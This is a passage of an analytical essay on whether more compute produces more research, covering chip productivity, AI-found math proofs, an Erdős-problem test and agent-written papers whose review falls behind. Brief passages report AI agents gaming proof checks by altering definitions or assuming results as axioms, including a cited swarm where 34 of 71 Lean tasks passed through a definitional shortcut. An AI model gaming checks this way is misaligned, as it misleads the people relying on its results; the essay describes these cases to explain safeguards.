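The measured fall in research productivity depends on which companies count as part of the chip industry. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions, and the fall ranged from eightfold under the most conservative to 26-fold under the broadest. Intel's data alone give a 347-fold fall, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that missing data from the early years could exaggerate the fall. Even if chip companies did spend far more for the same growth, ideas may not have become harder to find. Companies may have started counting more things as research. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that, in the economy generally, established firms may have moved towards research that protects their market position, which would lower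 measured productivity even if good ideas were as easy to find as before.

When Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed the data for the American economy, they could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating β from λ. They think similar criticism applies to the other cases. It certainly applies to chips, where Bloom and colleagues treated growth as constant, so any rise in spending would have appeared as an equal fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues answer that Moore's law held because companies treated the next doubling as a target and did the research needed to reach it. That is persuasive as history, but it doesn't establish how much slower progress would have been with half the researchers.

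Another objection concerns what counts as "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case, since each doubling adds as many transistors as all the previous ones combined. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the last doubling added about 80,000 times as many transistors per effective researcher as the first. Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about wording, and say a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

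Whether returns to chip research fell or rose depends on how output is measured, even though chips have an unusually clear unit of output. Measured in doublings of the transistor count, output grew logarithmically, with each doubling of research effort adding about five doublings, so returns fell. But the number of transistors itself rose far faster than effort, which means rising returns by that measure. For someone paying for research, the better unit depends on what the transistors are worth. Counting doublings makes sense if users notice a difference only when a computer becomes twice as fast.

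Crowding is perhaps the most important objection for AI, because many copies of a model can be added at once. Bloom and colleagues assumed λ was 1, partly because lower pay for less able researchers already corrects for some of the diminishing returns. But pay does not correct for duplication, since two equally good engineers who solve the same problem both earn a full salary. With λ at 0.75, research productivity in chips still falls by 5.1% a year. Crowding could explain the whole fall only if λ were zero, meaning extra researchers added nothing.

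Erdil and colleagues estimate that λ is about 0.39 for Stockfish, so doubling the number of tests at a given moment speeds up progress by only about 31%. Because each test uses computing time, this estimate comes closer than the chip data to measuring how much extra experiment compute speeds up progress. The effect may not be purely causal, because developers might run more tests when the program seems promising.

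Bloom and colleagues expect crowding to matter less when effort grows gradually, as it did over four decades of chip research. It would matter more for a company that started running a million AI researchers within a month. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, expects loss and repetition to increase as people put more agents on a problem. Jones's equation sets no upper limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill consider this implausible because even the best researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

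## Mathematics: large computations aimed at open problems

Mathematicians don't have to wait for an experiment to finish. An agent working on a theorem needs a model, the published literature and ordinary software, so almost all of its input is compute, and a computer can check the proof it produces. If buying more compute leads to more discovery in any field, it should do so in mathematics. Success in mathematics would be weaker evidence about other fields, because most of them lack an easy and reliable way to check results.

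### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Most of the AI results of 2026 use one called Lean. A Lean proof contains the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument, and usually builds on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step follows from earlier ones. In its coverage of ten results that OpenAI announced in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a proof either passes or fails this check, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

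Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but types "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean will accept a very short proof that is correct but useless for the original problem. Real cases are subtler. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an agent that worked on a problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and the statement remains open under a third.

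An agent can also cheat, for example by changing a definition so that the statement becomes trivially true, or by assuming the result as an axiom. Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean, guards against this. It compares the submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. People then have to judge only whether the trusted copy expresses what mathematicians meant and whether the answer matters, neither of which Lean can check.

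Formal proofs also take a lot of extra work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, with an 18-page argument. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib did not contain. Some of the compute in formal mathematics therefore goes into formalizing theorems that mathematicians have already proved.

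### The mathematics of repeated attempts

A reliable checker makes it practical to try the same problem thousands of times and keep whatever passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, after a thousand attempts and 99.995% after ten thousand. If p = 0, it stays at zero regardless of the number of attempts.

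If each attempt at a problem independently has a probability p = 0.001 of success, ten attempts give a 1% chance of solving it and a hundred give 9.5%. At first, then, the chance grows nearly in proportion to compute, much as an engine's work grows with the coal it burns. The growth slows later because a problem needs solving only once. In practice nobody knows p in advance, and it is hard to estimate from failures. A thousand attempts would all fail if p were zero, but there is still a 37% chance that they would all fail if p were 0.001.

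Results look different across many problems of unequal difficulty. Suppose a model attempts 100 open problems. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success on ten of them, 1% on another ten, 0.1% on a third ten, and 0.01% on a fourth ten. The model has no chance on the other sixty.

| Attempts per problem | Expected number solved | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.1 | |
| 10 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
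| 100 | 17.4 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 27.3 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 36.3 | 9.0 |
| 100,000 | 40.0 | 3.7 |

With each tenfold increase in attempts, the model solves roughly one more group of problems, so the total rises logarithmically over most of the range. The total can never exceed 40, because the model has no chance of solving the other 60 however many times it tries. A better model could raise that limit by having some chance of solving some of them.

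The formula counts an attempt as useful if it is correct, but someone still has to identify the correct ones. With p = 0.001, ten thousand attempts contain about ten correct proofs. A referee who mistakenly approves 1% of the wrong ones will also approve about a hundred of those, so about ten out of every eleven approved proofs will be wrong. More attempts don't improve this ratio. Checking proofs in Lean makes such mistakes very rare, provided the statement is formalized correctly, so large searches suit mathematics better than fields where people have to judge each result.

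The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Copies of one model share the same training and may all miss the same idea, so extra attempts can add less than the formula predicts. Agents that exchange notes are not independent either.

### The Riemann zeta function

The Riemann zeta function is a formula that mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The inputs at which it equals zero, called its zeros, determine how far the primes stray from their average spacing. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set, lie on one line. Since nobody could prove this, mathematicians tried to prove it for as large a share of the zeros as possible. *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (Lamzouri, 2026) traces the record from more than a third in 1974 to more than two-fifths in 1989 and about 42% more recently.

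In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas failed. When he told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (agents started by another agent). They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of small programs and reviewed one another's work, while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

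The new argument extends one that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973. Zeros can be repeated, as x² has a double zero at x = 0, and an unrepeated zero is called simple. Suppose there are N zeros up to some height, counting a double zero as two, and let m be the number of times each one repeats. Then:

number of simple zeros ≥ sum of (2 − m) = 2N − sum of m

Each simple zero adds 1 to the sum of 2 − m. The two copies of a double zero add nothing, and the three copies of a triple zero subtract 3 in total, so the sum cannot exceed the number of simple zeros. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, Montgomery showed that the sum of m is at most about 4N/3, so at least two-thirds of the zeros are simple. He needed the hypothesis to ensure that certain terms in his estimate are not negative.

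Claude's proof does not need that assumption. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026) explains that the proof instead uses an inequality about matrices to show that at least two-thirds of the zeros are both simple and on the line. A refinement raises the proportion to 67.25%. The proof relies on recent papers that had already removed the assumption from other parts of Montgomery's method, so the compute went into combining and extending ideas that people had published.

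Mathematicians have checked this result unusually thoroughly. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, who work at Anthropic, verified the proof and take responsibility for it. Two outside experts examined it at short notice, and a Lean version of the proof passes Comparator. Lamzouri then found a different, simpler proof of the same bounds, which also gave two new estimates. By October, *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) had raised the bound slightly, to 67.35%.

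The run also shows that p depends on how the agents work, not only on the problem. Claude made no progress with 650 quick ideas, then found a theorem when its agents worked longer and shared what they had learned. Success is harder to define because this was not the theorem Sumner had asked for. Judged strictly on whether it settled the Riemann hypothesis, the run would count as a failure.

Three months later Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis itself. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he released 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November instead of a conventional paper, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof checkers accepted the proof. Nobody has yet worked out what new ideas it contains. Mathematicians are also still reading a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro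 Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

The new proof would largely supersede the August result. Bui and Heath-Brown had already shown that at least 70.3% of the zeros are simple if the Riemann hypothesis is true. All the zeros would then also be on the line, so this exceeds the August bound of 67.35%. Few people expected that bound to be superseded so quickly. Anthropic had said that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and forecasters cited by Understanding AI gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another problem of this rank by the end of the year. Experts can evidently be very wrong about p, even for the most closely studied problem in mathematics.

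### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For 90 years mathematicians could not determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Two of the official problem's four versions allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid. Most mathematicians study a fluid with no outside force, as Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* explains.

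On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid can blow up under a smooth force. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model had found it in 88 hours. By OpenAI's account, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion output tokens, some 4,200 times as many as Claude used on the zeta function. OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

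OpenAI redirected its effort during the campaign rather than simply having the agents make 10,000 independent attempts. A hundred agents started on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, and found a blowup after about 50 hours. OpenAI then concluded that Navier–Stokes was within reach and shifted its effort. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it had also aimed the model at every other open Millennium problem and a few more. The whole campaign used about 300 billion output tokens, so more than half went to problems other than Navier–Stokes.

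OpenAI's public model GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", but that it is taking its time over the formal evaluation. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its agents may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check does not show whether the 166-page written proof that readers have been trying to follow is correct.

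Mathematicians also disagree about who deserves credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, working in his spare time, had spent about a year on closely related problems with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They built on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed for forcing fluids to blow up. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge published blowups for three sets of equations, including the Euler equations with an outside force.

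Buckmaster says OpenAI turned to the problem only after hearing of their progress, and that it pressed him to drop Alpöge, who works for a competitor, as a co-author. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts they had put into Codex. OpenAI agrees that it began on 1 September after hearing a rumor, but says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

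The dispute matters for the comparison with engines because it is about which inputs produced the result. A rumor that someone has solved a problem is evidence that p is above zero, which is valuable to anyone deciding where to spend millions of dollars. If the agents also got their approach from outside, compute deserves less of the credit; otherwise, they found within days a route that, according to Buckmaster, almost nobody was working on.

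Even then, the compute may mainly have produced the result sooner. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote on 7 September that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the Millennium problem but were close enough that solving it looked feasible. On 20 November the pair announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

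Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that if everyone behaved as OpenAI did, mathematicians would have to keep unfinished work secret. Both the zeta and Navier–Stokes results drew on ideas that people had shared, so more secrecy could also harm future research by leaving agents with less to build on.

### The 722 manuscripts and later results

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them. Many come with machine-checked Lean proofs, but OpenAI says the unformalized results could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), so people still have to review those. The release includes solutions to many of the difficult problems that Epoch AI had selected for a test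 in August, so at least part of it is important mathematics.

Three weeks later OpenAI announced three more results. One is a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a needle needs to turn around. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both so experts could study it.

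The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of another Millennium problem, but kept the 1,147-page proof private. OpenAI convened a committee of five outside physicists, which declared itself satisfied on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee reached this verdict by checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. Its members do not claim to fully understand the written proof.

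The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that the proof builds on a very complicated research program from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban. He believes "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On that view, the proof lacked skilled labor to carry out a known plan, and copies of an agent can supply that labor. Witten thinks the other half of the problem is a long way off because nobody has a comparable plan for it.

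A startup called Physical Superintelligence claims a similar success in quantum computing. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Clark, in *Import AI 480*, quotes the company as saying that its system, running a non-public Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of its run. Lean accepted that proof and the final version, which followed two improvements by the system. The account of the run comes from the startup, and Clark's company, Anthropic, made the model. The Lean check makes an error in the proof unlikely, but it does not show how much people helped or how many other conjectures the system had tried.

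### What announced successes leave out

In a lecture in 2026, Tao complained that evidence of this kind suffers from reporting bias: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A company that announces ten solved problems may have tried twenty, for a success rate of 50%, or two thousand, for a rate of 0.5%. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems, but that the company did not disclose their number or cost.

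Even with an honest count of failures, finding the conversion curve would require repeating the same run with different amounts of compute. OpenAI's 10,000 agents succeeded after 88 hours, but that result doesn't show whether 5,000 would have succeeded too, or whether the same 10,000 would fail in a second run. The zeta and Navier–Stokes results can't be treated as two points on one curve, because the model, the problem and the earlier research all differed. Companies also tend to use the most compute on the hardest problems, so announced results could make extra compute look useless even if it helped every time.

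The announcements establish that these systems can sometimes solve important problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the solution to the unit distance problem an existence proof, borrowing the term from mathematics. The comparison with coal also requires knowing how often the systems succeed and at what price.

### A test that counts failures

Epoch AI built such a test with Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. From 652 problems that were still open in August 2026, Bloom chose those he thought most interesting and difficult, and required that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The final set contains 68 conjectures, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. It gets one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search 476,000 mathematics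 papers offline.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours and proved another for $247 in 16 hours. Four other models, including two versions of Claude, solved none. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open problem.

AI's success rate depends heavily on which problems a test includes, so the rate from one test doesn't apply to mathematics as a whole. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another test, in which four AI systems attempted ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. Expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the problems, or 70%. In a third study, an agent tried all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had formalized and resolved nine, or 2.5%.

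Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. These attempts were less systematic, but they come closest to showing how the formula for repeated attempts works in practice.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---:|---:|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
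| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Astra solved two problems every time and failed on most of the others every time, as expected from a mix of easy and hard problems. Repetition helps with the problems in the middle of the table. If Astra's chance of solving problem 548 is one in three, a single attempt will usually fail, but at least one of three attempts will succeed 70% of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 98% of the time. Three attempts are far too few to be confident about that chance, though.

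Costs varied nearly sixfold even on problem 74, which Astra always solved, so the cost of one announced success is a poor guide to the cost of the next attempt. The attempts also seem to differ in substance. At first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126. These differences suggest that the attempts are at least partly independent, which makes repetition more promising.

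The 172 failures are harder to interpret. If Astra had a 1.7% chance of success on each attempt, it would still have a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 172. Two to five attempts at each problem are too few to distinguish a problem that Astra will never solve from one that it would solve within a hundred attempts.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five problems. Spending rose about elevenfold and the number of solutions two and a half times, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.4. The three extra solutions cost about $67,000 each, nearly seven times as much as each of the first two.

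Even an elasticity of 0.4 may be too high. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the original run at a cheaper model's prices, and the run actually cost around $37,000. With the extra spending, Astra also solved problem 1, which Epoch AI left out of the official score. Starting from three solutions for $37,000 lowers the elasticity to about 0.3.

Both estimates are far below 1, the value a literal comparison with coal requires. But they rest on only five solved problems, and Epoch AI varied the agent's setup as well as its budget. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude only that spending more finds more solutions, and they call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts.

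The test could also understate what Astra can do, because a model that finds a correct argument but can't formalize it within the budget scores nothing. On the other hand, the test gives the model a precise question to answer, so a system could solve all 68 problems and still be poor at deciding what to ask next. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statements is often much harder than proving them.

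Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. All 68 had been open two months earlier. OpenAI's unreleased model may have had a better chance of success on each attempt, or OpenAI may have made many more attempts. Only the second would be evidence that buying more compute for a given model produces more mathematics, and the list of solved problems does not show which explanation is right.

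## Theoretical papers by AI agents: when checking falls behind

Most tests in mathematics give an agent a precise question and use a proof assistant to check the answer. In most other theoretical research, such as optimization or thermodynamics, researchers choose their own questions, and someone has to read and judge the mix of proofs, approximations and computer calculations in their papers. This research needs the same few inputs as mathematics, so agents may be able to write plausible papers faster than people can tell which ones are right.

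### The Purdue experiment

Gusev and Bernal Neira, who study optimization at Purdue University, published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. They described a topic or a whole field to the agents and gave them papers, mathematical software and a computer where they could install anything else they needed. Then they told the agents to make original, correct and useful contributions and to keep going until stopped. The instructions also required a new agent with no memory of the work to review every result.

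The two researchers supplied no scientific ideas, but they chose which of the agents' candidate topics to turn into papers. The narrowest topic was a family of quantum algorithms for optimization, and the broadest was mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which covers optimization problems where some quantities must be whole numbers.

Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Everything ran on one machine through four subscriptions costing $800 a month in total. At metered prices, the first four weeks of use would have cost more than $15,000. That figure is rough, but it reflects the compute used better than the subscription price does, partly because one provider kept resetting its usage limits during the runs.

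The agents produced material for 45 potential papers. Of these, 22 were complete drafts, nine shared one long summary document, and 14 existed only as notes. The agents also proposed eight programs of laboratory experiments on catalysts. No one has carried out any of these programs.

Most of the claimed advances are modest. One draft is about how large a heat bath must be to keep a system on the boundary between two phases at a steady temperature. Earlier work had shown that a bath growing as N² is large enough for a system of size N. The draft claims that, for the systems it studies, the required size grows only as N^(3/2). Ignoring constants, that is a hundred times smaller when N is 10,000.

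Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they had not finished checking and cannot say what share of the rest is sound. Some claims have proofs in Lean, but they had not yet confirmed that the formal statements match the drafts. This check matters because in another research swarm they cite, agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition.

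Agents found every error the researchers know of. In one case, they had claimed certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. An agent later found in an audit that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs and new computations, the number fell to 203 in the final draft. None of the original bounds turned out to be false, but a reader of the first version would have trusted certificates that did not prove them.

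A full human review would take much longer than producing the work did. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume three working days for each of the 53 papers and laboratory programs. That comes to about 160 working days, or more than seven months for one person. They suspect that three days is too short for a careful check.

### Do small and large runs lie on one curve?

Gusev and Bernal Neira describe their experiment and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run as "points on one curve" relating results to the computation used. Part of this claim is well founded. With a fixed model, more compute allows more attempts, longer searches and more checking, and they cite studies in which models solved harder problems as a result.

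But the two runs used different models on different problems, which is also why the zeta and Navier–Stokes results can't be plotted on one curve. The checking differed too. OpenAI had a Lean proof, while much of the Purdue output had passed only a review by other agents.

The claim is informative only if it gives the curve's shape, since any two points lie on some curve. OpenAI's figure of $15 million for a comparable run is about a thousand times the metered cost at Purdue. If output were proportional to compute, the Navier–Stokes proof would have to be worth about 45,000 of the Purdue papers. With an elasticity of 0.3, close to the estimate from the Erdős problems, a thousand times the compute would yield only about 8 times the output (1,000^0.3 is roughly 8), and the proof would be worth about 360 papers. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth. Counting papers would make the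 larger run look far worse than the smaller one.

A proper test would repeat the run at several budgets and have experts judge random samples of the output without knowing which budget each sample came from.

The Purdue experiment does support a weaker claim about production. The researchers estimate that the agents spent most of the calendar time waiting for usage limits to reset, so more compute would probably have produced more candidates, though it would not have given the researchers more time to read them.

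### A model of the review limit

Suppose that agents produce P candidate results a month, reviewers can check R of them, and a share s of the checked candidates survives. The number of accepted results per month is then:

A = s × min(P, R)

The limit R is the reviewers' available working days divided by the days needed to check each candidate. If 53 candidates are produced in a month, and one full-time reviewer works 21 days a month and needs three days per candidate, R is 7 candidates a month. Nobody knows how many of the Purdue results will survive, so this example assumes that half do.

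| Change | Candidates produced | Candidates reviewable | Accepted results |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 53 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Ten times the compute | 530 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Half the review time | 53 | 14 | 7 |
| Both | 530 | 14 | 7 |

Ten times the compute adds 477 unread candidates a month and no accepted results, while halving the review time doubles accepted output. At Purdue's metered cost of about $280 per candidate, one reviewer can keep up with about $2,000 of compute a month. If the number of candidates is proportional to compute, accepted output rises in proportion to compute up to that level of spending, then stops rising (its elasticity drops from 1 to zero). A small pilot could therefore show output rising with compute, as an engine's work rises with fuel, without showing that a larger run would add no accepted results.

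The model underestimates output if agents can rank their own work. A reviewer who read only the seven highest-ranked of 530 candidates might accept nearly all of them, which would raise output from 3.5 towards 7. The accepted results might also be more important.

Agents could also use compute to make their work easier to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 24 research systems, 83% had publicly released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. The same share reported any check that results were new. These figures are approximate, particularly for novelty, where a second person classifying the systems agreed less often with the first. Still, they suggest that developers could do a lot to cut review time.

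Checking AI output takes time, but for most scientists who use AI today it is probably not yet the main limit. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in Codreanu and colleagues' survey of 637 scientists, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. The rest spend a quarter or less. This could change quickly if scientists go from using AI for a few tasks to receiving dozens of finished arguments from it. The survey also measured only how long scientists spent checking, so it doesn't show whether they caught the mistakes.

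### Whether the papers survive judgment

The survival share could be well below one half. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a screening of 700 Erdős problems with Google's Gemini that flagged 212 candidate solutions. Graders examined 200 of them and found that 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful, and most of those 13 were rediscoveries. With a survival share of 13 in 200, the reviewer in the model would accept about one result every two months.

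In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's papers would satisfy experts who had studied the same questions. They gave the agent the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade its answers. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was built for.

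For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own reasoning and separate credits for experiments. The agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They praised the literature reviews but found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing very hard to follow.

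The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak tests. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. An extra day did not fix either paper. More compute would probably not have helped either, since neither agent used even half of its reasoning budget, although both could see what remained and were encouraged to use it.

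Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program and saw nearly all the same failures.

Sol also produced some of the Purdue results that Gusev and Bernal Neira consider worth reading. The two findings are compatible. At Purdue the agents could abandon an unpromising question for an easier one, and the researchers wanted solid work of ordinary importance. The NeurIPS agents had to answer a particular question to the standard of a top conference.

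A third system shows how much the task matters. Google's ScientistTwo used Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments, yet nine human reviewers rated 33 of its papers about as highly as accepted human papers, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Its problems came with programs that scored each attempt, so the system did not have to judge its own progress. Google's own researchers ran the evaluation, and the system around the model also differed, so the automatic scores may explain only part of its success.

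### The same problem in software

Software developers have used AI heavily for longer than most theorists, and they leave detailed records. They save changes as "commits", submit them for approval as "pull requests", and eventually publish a version for users, called a "release". In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

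| Measure | Output after adopting all three generations of AI tools, relative to no adoption |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The gains shrink as measures get closer to what users receive. A release may contain more than it used to, so a 30% rise in releases could understate the benefit. But on four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use of newly launched apps, even though the number of new apps had generally grown. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

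The data also allow a less rigid version of the review model. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and it would be zero if output always equaled the smaller of the two. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, the output of one stage is:

Y = (½U⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

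U is the AI's contribution and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling U alone raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and larger increases never exceed that. The strict minimum in the review model therefore only slightly exaggerates how much human effort limits output.

People can also loosen the limit by checking less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of approved pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 2.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but its number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

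The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, the number with a written human comment still grew about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39). That is only slightly more than the growth in reviewers, so the amount of careful reviewing per person barely rose. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment, and the share of pull requests that received automated review grew from 19% to 84%.

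The company's quality measures did not get noticeably worse. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that some of the earlier human review was unnecessary. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

The company also paid far more for each extra pull request. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. At face value, these figures imply an elasticity of pull requests to spending of about 0.2. The true figure is probably higher, because many developers had been using Cursor, a competing tool whose cost the calculation omits. Models and prices also changed in those months, so the estimate doesn't show how output scales with spending on a single model.

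Human review is also thin in software development. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, although maintainers may have read some without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organizations with AI projects, human review tends to decline as signs of automation increase. The typical gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so part of it may reflect which contributors use AI.

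### Letting AI do the reviewing

If agents could judge research reliably, review capacity would grow with compute and the limit would largely disappear. They would not need to be perfect, because human review is weak. In trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarize, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters inserted into manuscripts. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees, and according to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

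AI feedback already helps authors. The organizers of two major conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning, tested a Google review tool in 2026. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92.1% of participants found the feedback helpful, and that 35.4% of theory authors discovered gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These results show that the tool can find real problems, but they don't measure how many it misses.

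The evidence on what automated checkers miss is mixed. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite tests in which checkers caught nearly all the execution failures that experimenters had inserted when the logs were available, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. An agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 physics papers, which human reviewers rarely have time to do, and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of the papers. In another study, people found invented or unsupported claims in papers that had passed automated review.

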